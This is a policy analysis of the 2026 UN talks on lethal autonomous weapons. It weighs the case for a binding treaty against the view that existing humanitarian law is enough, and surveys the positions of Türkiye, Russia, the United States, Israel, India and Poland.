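| I: weapons covered | First reading, then a revised version on Thursday morning | Close to a compromise that could lead to consensus |
| II: existing law | First reading, with a revised version circulated on Wednesday night | Broad support but no consensus, and more changes needed |
| III: bans and the human role | First reading, then a revised version on Thursday afternoon and Friday morning | Converging ideas on how to express the human role and put it into practice |
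| IV: review and testing | First reading | Useful suggestions, with more work needed alongside Box III |
| V: responsibility | First reading | Broad support but no consensus, and more changes needed |

Liu and Harjani, two researchers from Singapore who attended the session, were less hopeful in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). They agreed that consensus was emerging on including "identify" in Box I, although states still disagreed about how to include it. They thought a compromise on "lethal" had become less likely because the states that wanted the word were now asking for more. The group had also struggled to find wording on the human role, they wrote, partly because IHL does not define the terms in the draft. With one session left, they considered full consensus unrealistic.

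Varella gave more weight to the growing support for negotiations, and worried that the search for wording acceptable to everyone sometimes distracted the group from its purpose. ACGO's *Geneva* (2026), by a University of Halle research team that surveyed delegations' positions during the week, emphasised how complex and slow the process was.

These accounts differ mainly in emphasis. In den Bosch was describing ideas that were moving closer together, while Liu and Harjani were looking for agreed wording. As chair, he also had good reason to sound encouraging, because he needed delegations to keep compromising. Still, Austria was similarly optimistic, which suggests that he was not simply making a bad week sound better. His claim that Box I was close to a compromise looks most doubtful on the word "lethal", where Liu and Harjani saw positions hardening.

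In den Bosch also promised a written summary by the end of March or early April, which UNODA lists as working paper CCW/GGE.1/2026/WP.2. He said he would issue it under his own authority. He had described his summary of the September 2025 session as a way to capture his understanding of the work and keep an informal record. So neither the March summary nor his closing speech committed any delegation to his account of what it had accepted.

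Delegations settled mostly procedural matters that week. Nobody objected to the chair's plan to leave adoption of the report to September and circulate a draft well beforehand. He would also produce a new rolling text without the division into boxes. His method allowed the group to record provisional agreement on uncontested passages, but he identified no provisionally agreed paragraph in his closing speech. The group came closest to settling the inclusion of "identify", but even that depended on a clarification that states were still drafting. Boxes II and V had broad support, while the word "lethal", the human role and most of Box IV remained under discussion. Human Rights Watch reported that in September, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changing even widely supported provisions.

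## The case for negotiating a binding treaty now

Governments that wanted a treaty had to show that autonomous weapons need their own rules and that states had talked long enough to start writing them. The 42-state joint statement, which Brazil drafted with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, dealt mainly with timing. Its sponsors admitted that the rolling text was still "a work in progress" but were willing to let negotiators finish it. They also saw growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the draft's term for the human role.

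Other delegations made similar arguments on 2 March, according to the United Nations transcript. Austria's delegate said the time was right for negotiations after more than ten years of deliberation. The Philippine delegate said that negotiating a protocol was the only stage left. New Zealand's delegate wanted a workable starting point rather than perfection.

Some governments objected to having a binding treaty at all, as well as to the wording. Türkiye's delegate told the group at its last session that its work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor serve as the basis for one, according to a later United Nations transcript. Neither better drafting nor more years of discussion will win over a government that opposes any treaty. The joint statement therefore shows that the text was ready for states that wanted to negotiate, but it is little evidence of whether the others would join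 them. The case for persuading the others depends on what a treaty would add.

### Law written for human decisions

France's ambassador said on 2 March that international humanitarian law took shape before anyone had conceived of autonomous weapons, and that a new instrument should clarify how the law applies to them. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) makes this argument most fully.

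Under international humanitarian law, people are supposed to judge each target in its circumstances, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge before the weapon has found a target. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the search area and at any time while the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. In its view, the user can do this only if the targets, the area and the time are strictly limited.

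Existing treaties don't specify those limits for autonomous weapons in general, and governments disagree about which of them the law already implies. They also disagree about what counts as one attack. If a weapon can strike ten times, a lawyer could treat each strike as a separate attack or the whole mission as a single attack. The choice affects proportionality, because a commander who treats the mission as one attack might weigh the civilian deaths from one strike against the military advantage of all ten. The ICRC favours treating each strike as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon.

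The American delegate made a strong counterargument on 2 March. He said states have used such weapons for decades without legal controversy, including air defences, loitering munitions and systems that protect ships and vehicles from incoming fire. If existing law was adequate for those weapons, it might be adequate for their successors too.

According to the ICRC's paper, armies have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with a human supervisor who could intervene. Those limits help explain why the weapons caused so little controversy, and a treaty would keep them in place as armies turn to other targets and more crowded places. But armies adopted those limits without a treaty, and the ICRC itself thinks that a rigorous legal review under existing law should already produce many of the limits it proposes. The advantage of a treaty is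 that states would adopt the same limits.

### A strike that nobody foresaw

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric issued a joint appeal for a treaty on 25 August 2026. They warned that without clear rules, accountability would become "increasingly elusive". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) reflects a similar concern that the commander, the operator and the developer might all escape responsibility. The ICRC's legal paper does not cover accountability, so the claim needs to be tested on a case.

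Suppose soldiers travel to the front in converted utility trucks. Their enemy programs the truck's shape and heat signature into an autonomous drone. An enemy commander orders a six-hour search along twenty kilometres of road, and an operator enters the settings and launches the drone. In the fourth hour it finds a matching truck and destroys it, killing a family fleeing the fighting. The equipment worked as its makers intended, and nobody wanted or foresaw this strike.

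The commander would be hard to convict of a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, covers attacks intentionally directed at civilians, and this commander meant to hit soldiers. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, but not negligence, as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. By that standard, a commander who knew that families were using the road and launched anyway might be guilty, but carelessly failing to check would not be enough. Superiors can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but a drone can't commit a crime. A national military court could still punish the commander for negligence if its own law allowed that.

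**The operator** followed an order that didn't look unlawful, and probably knew less than the commander about who was on the road.

The developer may have known that civilians drive the same model of truck, but didn't choose where to send the drone. A criminal court would generally need proof that the developer knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Civil claims face other obstacles, such as a 1988 US Supreme Court ruling that protects military contractors who follow the government's specifications and warn it of dangers they know about.

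**The state** is the easiest to hold responsible, because it answers for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The ICRC would probably find a violation here if the army had reason to expect civilian trucks on the road. In its view, activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. If the army had good reason to believe all civilians had left, there might be no violation, just as when a pilot makes a reasonable mistake with an ordinary bomb.

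The law therefore still applies to the family's deaths. Somebody decided to launch the drone, and a state may owe compensation. The gap is in individual criminal responsibility, and it is widest when no one person has all the relevant knowledge. The developer knew that the target profile also fitted civilian trucks, and the commander knew that civilians were on the road. If neither knew both facts, each could honestly deny having foreseen the strike. This can happen with other complex weapons too, but with an autonomous one there may be nobody who looks at the truck before the weapon hits it.

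The December draft from the GGE on LAWS would narrow this gap only indirectly. It would not create a new crime, lower the standard of guilt or give the family a right to compensation. However, a commander trained as it recommends would find it harder to plead ignorance of the drone's weaknesses. In this case, the draft would do more to prevent the death than to identify who is responsible for it, because it also advises states to limit the types of target, the area and the duration, which might have prevented the strike altogether.

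### Clear rules for commanders and manufacturers

At the closing meeting on 6 March, Belgium's delegate said that military commanders need a clear framework because they will have to answer for whatever goes wrong, according to the United Nations transcript. He said that defence companies, scientists and developers want guidance that would reduce their legal risks. Recent AI summits in Spain and India, he added, had shown the same demand across the whole supply chain, including the AI industry.

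On Monday France had also asked for legal certainty, and Mexico for a legal framework offering certainty and transparency. Austria wanted the same legal rules to apply to everyone. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC adds that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns. This argument could appeal to governments that expect to buy or build autonomous weapons, because it presents the treaty as helpful to their own forces.

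The draft may not provide that certainty. A commander who reads that human control must be "context-appropriate", or that it must be possible to limit a weapon's effects "as required by IHL", will still need legal advice. A treaty would also bind only the states that joined it, so Austria's level playing field might not include the strongest armies.

One of the ICRC's proposals would be much easier to apply. It would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A utility truck is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it for a military purpose, so this rule would have prohibited the drone's search for trucks. An earlier draft contained the restriction, according to Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*. The December 2025 version advised states to restrict use to "military objects", a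 looser term. The draft report of July 2026 dropped the restriction, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Negotiators could restore it, but its removal suggests that seeking consensus can lead them to drop some of a text's clearest rules.

### Acting before the weapons spread

Guterres's 2026 deadline came from a joint call he made with Spoljaric in October 2023 (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). In their 2026 appeal, they wrote that the gap between the technology and the rules had widened since then.

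The ICRC cites the history of earlier bans to argue for acting quickly. It considers the most successful bans to be those that states agreed before armies had used the weapons, such as the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. States acted late on landmines, restricting them in 1980, tightening the restrictions in 1996 and agreeing a separate ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. The number of victims fell greatly, but some armies still have the mines because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential enemies do.

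That reluctance is also a reason to doubt the comparison with lasers. Armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, but a drone that can keep fighting after jamming cuts its link to the pilot has obvious military value. States may therefore treat autonomous weapons more like landmines, even if the negotiations start early.

It is also unclear whether autonomous weapons are already being used against people. Belgium's delegate said that AI-driven autonomous systems were already attacking people, although he gave no examples. According to the ICRC's paper, armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people, and Guterres and Spoljaric described the world as "dangerously close" to autonomous attacks on humans. If they are right, states could still ban weapons that target people before those weapons are in general use, but that chance is already disappearing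 if Belgium's delegate is right.

Supporters of a treaty say its rules should cover what a weapon does rather than how it works, so that they would still apply to new technology. This is their answer to the risk that a treaty written too early could become outdated. The draft largely takes this approach, and its description of the weapons allows for later changes.

The Review Conference in November ended without a negotiating mandate after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the parties will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*). By then, 14 years will have passed since the first informal meeting of experts. The delay supports the claim that technology moves faster than the talks, but it also makes a treaty within the CCW less likely to arrive in time.

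### The moral argument and weapons that target people

Guterres's objection is moral as well as legal. In July 2026 he called it "morally repugnant" for machines to select a target and take a life without human control and judgement, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The ICRC (2022) objected that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. Norway's delegate said in March that these weapons raise special concern because they move people further from those decisions.

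According to the ICRC's own legal paper, a human always decides to launch the weapon, so the common slogan that machines should not decide to kill is slightly misleading. But there may be no human who has considered the particular person the weapon kills and judged that killing this person is justified.

Some people would reply that the outcome matters more than whether a human makes the decision. Frightened or vengeful soldiers also kill people they should spare, and if a machine killed fewer such people, banning it would lead to more deaths. An artillery crew may never see its victims either. Supporters of a ban can answer that killing someone without human judgement is wrong however accurate the weapon is, which is a claim about values that test results can't settle.

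They also have a more practical answer, which is that machines may do worst at recognising people whom the law protects. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender might look much like one raising it to fire. A wounded soldier can become protected within seconds. Even governments interpret some signals differently. According to the ICRC, Canada and the United States are among those that treat a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France treat it as surrender. The ICRC also fears that swarms of such weapons would kill soldiers who were already out of the fight and leave no survivors.

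In August 2026 the ICRC proposed wording for a ban. States would prohibit the development and use of LAWS that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The first part closely follows the 1997 landmine treaty, which fits the ICRC's view that mines are rudimentary autonomous weapons. The ICRC also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. Article 36 shares Stop Killer Robots' concern about bias in these systems.

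The proposed ban would cover weapons that search for people, so a drone that searches for tanks would remain legal even though it would probably kill the crew. States made a similar distinction when they banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The distinction fits the legal concern, because a tank is easier to identify as a lawful target than a person is. It fits the moral argument less well, because nobody has considered the crew members individually either.

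### What supporters of a treaty disagree about

The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapons and strictly limit the rest. Its plan is a "two-tier" approach like the draft's, but considerably stricter.

| ICRC recommendation | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Bans use when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires |
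| Ban weapons that target people | Contains no such ban |
| Allow only military objectives by nature as targets | Advises states to restrict use to "military objects" |
| Limit the duration, area and number of strikes | Advises states to limit them |
| Allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Advises a defined perimeter to reduce the likelihood of civilian harm |
| Require human supervision and the ability to intervene, as far as feasible, or else self-destruction or neutralisation | Advises timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar mechanisms |

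The July version restored the requirements on predictability and traceability that had been dropped from the December text. It still lacked two provisions the ICRC wanted, but the ICRC called it a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and wanted them to take place in 2027. The ICRC seems to have judged that it could argue for the two provisions more effectively once negotiations had begun. The risk is that governments would treat the draft as the most they would accept rather than as a starting point.

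Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) proposed adding an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. The December draft calls human judgement and control necessary but does not clearly ban weapons that lack them.

Supporters also differ on how much new law they want. France's ambassador saw no purpose in standards that apply only to autonomous weapons, because they could fragment IHL. Ireland's delegate said she agreed with him about the group's purpose, but also wanted specific measures that would strengthen the law. The ICRC says some of its proposals go beyond existing IHL. The joint statement could unite these governments because it asked them only to begin negotiations and left open how far a treaty should go.

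They mostly agreed on starting within the CCW, and Guterres and Spoljaric called the Review Conference the clearest path to a treaty. Belgium's delegate accepted the wish to stay in the CCW but said the convention exists to serve the world.

Halfway through the Review Conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The CCW talks are blocked for now, so those governments could wait for them to resume or negotiate elsewhere, as others did on landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could avoid Russia's veto, but Russia would be unlikely to join it.

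## The case that existing law is enough

Opponents of new law accept that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons. They think it already covers these weapons well enough, so a treaty would add nothing useful and might do harm. Liu and Harjani call the adequacy of existing law a key question for any future regulation. Russia, the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye all resist at least part of what the treaty's supporters want, but their reasons differ, and India barely argues that existing law is enough.

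### Where the five governments differ

Russia argues most firmly that existing law is enough. At a meeting of the Review Conference's preparatory committee, the week after the expert group finished its work in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that IHL fully applies to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for adding preventive restrictions or bans, according to the United Nations transcript. He said human control was important for ensuring compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own form of control. One army could then require an operator to approve every strike, while another could require an operator only to set the search area. Later in the meeting he also opposed new norms on explosive weapons in populated areas, again on the grounds that existing law was sufficient. Russia therefore seems to object as much to new limits on weapons in general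 as to limits on autonomy.

The American argument rests on experience. The American delegate said on 2 March that LAWS include air defences and other systems that armies have used lawfully for decades. If so, armies have already tested the law on them. The United States still wanted the talks to continue. In September its delegate asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. So the United States was willing to clarify existing law in some detail but opposed making the result binding.

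In written remarks to the UN Secretary-General in 2024, Israel described existing law as a sufficient framework for any future use of LAWS in armed conflict and warned against treating newer concepts, such as human control, as if they were rules of IHL. In September 2026, Israel's delegate welcomed the group's report but stressed that it did not prejudge the nature of what states had agreed. Neither statement explicitly rejects a treaty, but by November *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (Foulkes, 2026) listed Israel with the United States and Russia among the countries resisting binding controls. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* named the same three as opponents.

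India fits least well in this group because it did not claim that existing law is complete. Its delegate said in September that the rules should keep pace with the technology, and called the agreed elements a strong and balanced foundation. India was still cautious about a treaty. It wanted more time for deliberation, protection for civilian research, and recognition that states face different security conditions.

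Türkiye accepted the elements only as a description of duties each state already has, and opposed using them as the basis for a treaty.

Self-interest may explain some of this. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons. Their arguments could still be right, but this motive is a good reason to check them carefully.

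### Rules that do not depend on the technology

The rule against attacking civilians is the same for a bayonet and a drone. Proportionality, too, compares the expected harm with the military advantage, whatever weapon causes the harm. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that the law of armed conflict applies to future weapons as well as existing ones. General rules like these have advantages over a new treaty because they cover weapons that nobody has thought of yet, and the most basic of them bind every state, while a treaty binds only the states that join it.

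Israel added in its 2024 remarks that capabilities alone are not enough to judge these weapons. Whether an attack is lawful also depends on where and how people use the weapon, and on how much they contribute to the process. An autonomous torpedo might be lawful in an empty stretch of ocean but unlawful in a busy harbour. A rule based only on the torpedo's software would either ban the lawful use or allow the unlawful one.

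Supporters of a treaty agree that the general rules apply, but say they leave too much for each government to decide alone. At a meeting in September, Austria's delegate warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. The ICRC told the meeting that the group's report restated general principles but did not turn them into the operational guidance that developers and users of these weapons need.

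The American delegate partly supported this complaint. He said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to LAWS and when states should review modified systems. A government can consistently believe that the law is complete and that lawyers have not finished applying it. But until they finish, the law gives commanders less help than the word "sufficient" implies.

Governments also disagree about what the existing law contains. Brazil's delegate said the final report failed to recognise that IHL already implies a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. If states can't agree on whether current law includes that ban, they can't all mean the same thing when they call the law enough. They could settle the question in shared guidance or military manuals rather than a treaty. The best answer from supporters of a treaty is that governments can abandon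 guidance more easily than a treaty when it becomes inconvenient.

### Would autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Russia's delegate said in September that lethal autonomous weapons have large advantages and could significantly reduce the harm that international humanitarian law is meant to limit. Israel similarly said in 2024 that such weapons may serve humanitarian purposes and help armies comply with the law.

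Neither government explained how, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may shoot because waiting could be fatal. An army that risks only a drone can let it wait, look again and leave. The drone's software doesn't get tired or angry, and a munition that steers itself into a truck's engine can carry less explosive than a shell fired at the road. If these advantages prove real in combat, more civilians would die under a ban. This is probably the most important argument against strict new rules.

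"Precision" can mean reliably hitting the selected object or selecting the right one, and a weapon with excellent aim can still choose the wrong target. A drone that flies into the middle of a converted utility truck is precise in the first sense, even if the people inside are a family fleeing the fighting. Better guidance improves aim much more than target selection.

The ICRC replies that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. This is a reasonable warning against trusting promises about technology, but weak evidence about autonomy, because civilian deaths also depend on how many targets an army attacks, how powerful its bombs are and how much harm its commanders will accept. More accurate weapons could even increase total deaths if they made targets easier to find and attack.

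Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says the organisation has documented Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza, some of them based on AI, and assessed the risks to civilians. According to public accounts, the best-known of these tools are decision-support systems. Their record is relevant to how armies use AI, but we can't tell from it whether a weapon that selects its own targets would kill more civilians or fewer.

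It is unclear whether lethal autonomous weapons have killed anyone in battle, according to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. Its *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026) mentions the case that UN reports often cite, in which Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones allegedly hunted and killed fighters in Libya in 2020. It adds that governments and manufacturers seem unwilling to say whether cases like this involved fully autonomous weapons.

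Air defences have a longer record, which includes serious mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, operating largely automatically, misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three aircrew. These errors show that weapons can go decades without a major legal dispute and still misidentify what they attack, though not that the batteries were unlawful or that people would have done better under the same pressure.

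Better evidence would come from comparing autonomous strikes with strikes where a person chose the target, in similar places and against similar enemies. Researchers would need the weapons' logs, the armies' records and investigations on the ground. No such comparison seems to be public, and neither Russia nor Israel offered figures to support its claim. Supporters of a treaty also have no figures showing that autonomous weapons kill more civilians.

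Varella reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2026 that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the US government over military use of its model Claude. Amodei was talking about the large general-purpose models of the time, so his judgement has little bearing on a radar-guided gun, which does not need such a model.

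The lack of evidence weakens the case for a permanent ban based only on accuracy, because later weapons might be more accurate. It equally weakens the argument that militaries should field these weapons now to spare civilians. A treaty could address some of this uncertainty by requiring tests and allowing uses in which a system has proved reliable.

### Useful defences and civilian research

An active protection system on a tank has a fraction of a second to stop an incoming rocket, so no person could approve each shot. The United States counts such systems as LAWS. A treaty that banned everything in the category would leave the tank's crew without this protection. China's delegate raised a related concern in March, warning states not to rule out lawful technologies that may emerge later. Israel has urged a careful pace because understanding of the technology may change.

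Supporters reply that covering a weapon does not mean banning it, a point Ireland and France both made on 2 March, according to the United Nations transcript. Most defensive weapons of this kind would also meet the ICRC's proposed limit on targets, because an enemy missile is a military objective by nature.

Read literally, the ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and civilian objects could forbid autonomous air defences over a city, even though their whole purpose may be to protect civilians. Negotiators could write an exception, but the example supports the opponents' warning that an early, general rule can prohibit weapons it was not meant to cover.

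India is more concerned about the technology that weapons share with civilian products than about the weapons themselves. The same software can help a delivery drone avoid power lines and an attack drone fly beneath them. A country that buys such software abroad might lose access if suppliers began to treat it as a weapon component. In September India's delegate also asked states not to stigmatise emerging technologies.

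India wanted a line on civilian research and offered two sentences from the group's earlier reports. The first, from 2017, was that the group's work should not hamper civilian research or access to it. The second, from 2019, was that states should not restrict research on autonomous technologies solely because someone could use them in weapons. Türkiye proposed its own version in March, under which the description of LAWS would not affect civilian or dual-use technology that states developed and used in line with international law.

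Supporters of a treaty have little reason to oppose the general idea of protecting dual-use technology. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers didn't stop surgeons from using lasers. Some campaigners share India's concern about access. Maat for Peace, an Egyptian organisation that wants to ban some autonomous weapons, asked the September meeting for technology transfers to developing countries to prevent a monopoly. The dual-use argument is therefore mostly a request for a protective clause, which a treaty could include.

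The wording would still matter. India's 2019 sentence protects research, and Türkiye's version also covers the use of dual-use technology, which could include the target-recognition software inside a weapon. A government might cite the clause to argue that the treaty does not restrict its software, although the reference to international law would limit that argument.

### Rivals who stay outside a treaty

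A government that gives up a useful weapon may have to fight one that has kept it. In September, Singapore's delegate said that many states would consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but that a premature one would fall short of that standard. He argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to develop and operate LAWS stayed out. His warning carries some weight because he also said Singapore shared the hope for binding rules.

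The strongest recent example is the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Le Poidevin mentions that some European countries have withdrawn from it because of Russian threats. They had accepted the ban even though Russia never joined.

Major powers have been reluctant to accept even commitments weaker than a binding treaty. China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The article also quotes Horowitz, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, as warning that multilateral negotiations on such rules risk losing touch with realities on the ground.

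The ICRC answers that treaties have successfully banned or restricted biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. The Philippine delegate said in September that autonomous weapons concern every country and that states should not leave the discussion mainly to the great military powers. A treaty among willing states could also shape what their companies build and sell. The argument about rivals is partly circular when a major power makes it, because that power's own absence would help make the treaty ineffective.

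Existing law faces the same problem, since an army must obey the rule of distinction even if its enemy ignores it. But an army rarely gains much by attacking civilians, whereas it might lose battles if it gave up autonomous drones. The argument is therefore strong against a broad ban on useful weapons, but much weaker against duties to test weapons and train operators, which would help an army even if its enemy did neither.

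### New terms and the meaning of old law

Israel's most distinctive argument, made in its 2024 remarks, is that concepts like control, predictability and reliability are different from the primary rules of IHL, such as bans on particular weapons and rules on targeting. These concepts may help an army follow the rules or matter in other branches of law, but Israel considers it a mistake to treat them as rules of IHL or build prohibitions from them. It also says that international law does not require "human control" over weapons. On this point it differs from Russia, which calls control important but wants to choose the form.

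The danger is that a treaty on autonomous weapons could change legal arguments about other weapons. If it banned autonomous weapons for being unpredictable, a lawyer might ask whether an older weapon, such as an artillery piece whose shells scatter widely, was now unlawful too. A government outside the treaty might instead conclude that anything requiring a new ban must have been legal before.

In March, according to Varella, Pakistan gave the supporters' reply that states should ask whether the safeguards can meet the challenges of this century, rather than whether the words already appear in IHL. This is a good reason to write new rules, but they could still alter old ones. A sentence preserving existing obligations would help prevent that. Panama's delegate, who worried that a weak text might erode the law, made a similar point in September when he said nobody could interpret the agreed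 elements in a way that conflicted with existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Israel worries instead that a strong text might stretch the law.

The dispute can affect commercial contracts as well as treaties. Varella cites the reported wording of an agreement between OpenAI and the US defence department, under which the company's AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If Israel is right that international law contains no such requirement, the limit depends on domestic law, regulations and the department's own policy, which the department can change.

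### How Türkiye joined consensus without accepting new duties

Türkiye's statement of 4 September 2026 shows how a government can accept a text while denying that it creates obligations. In den Bosch had opened a short formal meeting to record how the expert group understood its description of the weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate used it to read a statement that his government had prepared for after the adoption of the group's report. The group adopted the report later that day.

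A state can let a text pass without objecting and still explain how it interprets it. Türkiye said it was ready to join on the understanding that the elements did not create new obligations or change existing ones. It called the qualifications in paragraph 46(a), part of the report's recommendations, essential to its agreement. Under the recommendations as In den Bosch presented them a week later, the Review Conference would endorse the elements without prejudging their nature or the result of future discussions. This wording in the report supported part of Türkiye's reading.

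Türkiye then listed six paragraphs, among others, in which it understood the word "must" to describe only duties that a state already had. In the July draft, paragraphs 31 to 34 contained the prohibitions, according to the ICRC (2026). If the numbering had not changed, Türkiye was applying its reading to prohibitions as well as duties.

Additional Protocol I already requires its parties to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, as Stop Killer Robots reminded delegates in March. France is a party, so "must" in the paragraph on reviews would restate its existing duty. Türkiye has not joined the protocol, and said each state should conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations. On this reading, the same sentence can require France to conduct reviews without placing any new duty on Türkiye.

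Customary international law could still have bound Türkiye. Its rules apply without a treaty because states generally follow them and believe that the law requires it. If Türkiye had silently accepted a text that repeatedly used "must", lawyers might later have cited its acceptance as evidence of such a belief. Türkiye therefore said that accepting the wording did not mean recognising it as settled customary law, and called the elements a "technical reference".

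In the rest of its statement, Türkiye sought to protect its weapons and industry. It said the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control. It understood one paragraph to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits a human had already authorised. It also said nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research or require anyone to share source code or training data. Supporters who want investigators to be able to trace why a weapon attacked may find it hard to accept that code and data could be withheld.

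In den Bosch agreed to Türkiye's request to put the statement on the record and publish it on the convention's website, but the statement did not become the group's interpretation. Other states can read the same paragraphs differently, and Türkiye remains bound by its treaties and by customary rules such as distinction. Because the report was not binding, the statement mainly protects Türkiye against anything others might later base on the report.

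Supporters of a treaty can also use recorded understandings. Colombia's delegate wanted future negotiations to be based on the report and In den Bosch's explanation of which weapons it covers. Both sides can therefore cite the September consensus text, along with separate statements about what it meant.

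## Poland's opposition to restrictions

Poland has been warier of new rules on autonomous weapons than many of its allies, but the available evidence doesn't show that it opposes every restriction. The signs of its reluctance come from votes and documents. According to United Nations transcripts, its delegation did not speak at the opening meeting on 2 March and was not among the first six to discuss the final report at the closing meeting on 6 March. UNODA lists five working papers for 2026, none of them from Poland. Polish diplomats may have spoken at the eight meetings in between or on the two closed evenings, so Poland's absence from these records is weak evidence of its position.

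Neither Le Poidevin in March nor a November report by the Polish news agency PAP, published in Nasz Dziennik as *ONZ* (2026), named Poland among the opponents of binding rules, although both listed only examples. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. It is unclear whether the dozen includes Poland.

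### Basic standards, but no over-regulation

On 26 March 2025 the Republic of Poland (2025) sent the UN a short submission on military AI, in reply to a General Assembly resolution. Poland wanted such systems to be human-centric and accountable, and called compliance with international humanitarian law crucial. It also asked governments to study whether AI could escalate a crisis by accident and how it might affect weapons of mass destruction. But it warned that this work "should not lead to over-regulation", because it wanted the technology to develop responsibly but stably.

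The submission does not mention autonomous weapons or Russia, and takes no position on a treaty. It encourages states to discuss possible multilateral arrangements on military AI. A government with these views could accept much of the December draft.

Evidence from 2023 is similar. *Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Faces Challenges*, published that June by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), said that some countries, such as Russia and Israel, saw no need for further rules, while others, including Poland, wanted to define basic standards. It said these standards could take the form of a CCW protocol, a political declaration or a code of conduct. In the same year, Poland joined the United States, the United Kingdom and four other countries in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons to the expert group. The articles included prohibitions, but based them on existing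 IHL.

Poland therefore seems willing to accept limits that follow from current law but reluctant to go much further. Governments often hold such mixed positions without explaining them in public. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) found that the debate can falsely appear to be a simple choice about whether to negotiate a treaty.

### Poland's votes at the General Assembly

The General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but they require governments to take a public position. In November 2023 the Assembly's disarmament committee passed the first one by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). Poland neither opposed it nor abstained.

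A year later Poland did abstain, along with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution. Poland was more cautious than its most powerful ally, the United States, which neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

Poland may have abstained on the 2024 resolution more because of the forum than because of restrictions. The resolution set up consultations in New York, and some governments wanted to keep the subject in Geneva. But the other five eastern European countries that abstained also have reason to fear Russia, so security probably played a part.

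The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations. It passed in committee by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025)), and in the full Assembly by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025)). These totals do not show how Poland voted. Fifteen states had abstained in 2024, so at least eight of them did not abstain again in 2025.

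In December 2025, the Assembly also voted on a separate resolution on military AI, which set up informal exchanges in Geneva. Five countries opposed it, including Russia, the United States and Israel, according to the United Nations. Poland neither opposed it nor abstained, so presumably voted in favour.

Poland did not join the September 2025 statement in favour of negotiations on autonomous weapons, and neither did the Baltic states or Ukraine. More than a dozen NATO members did, including France, Germany and Finland, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Not joining is weaker evidence of opposition than a vote, because a government can decline to sign a statement without objecting to it.

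### The argument from the Russian threat

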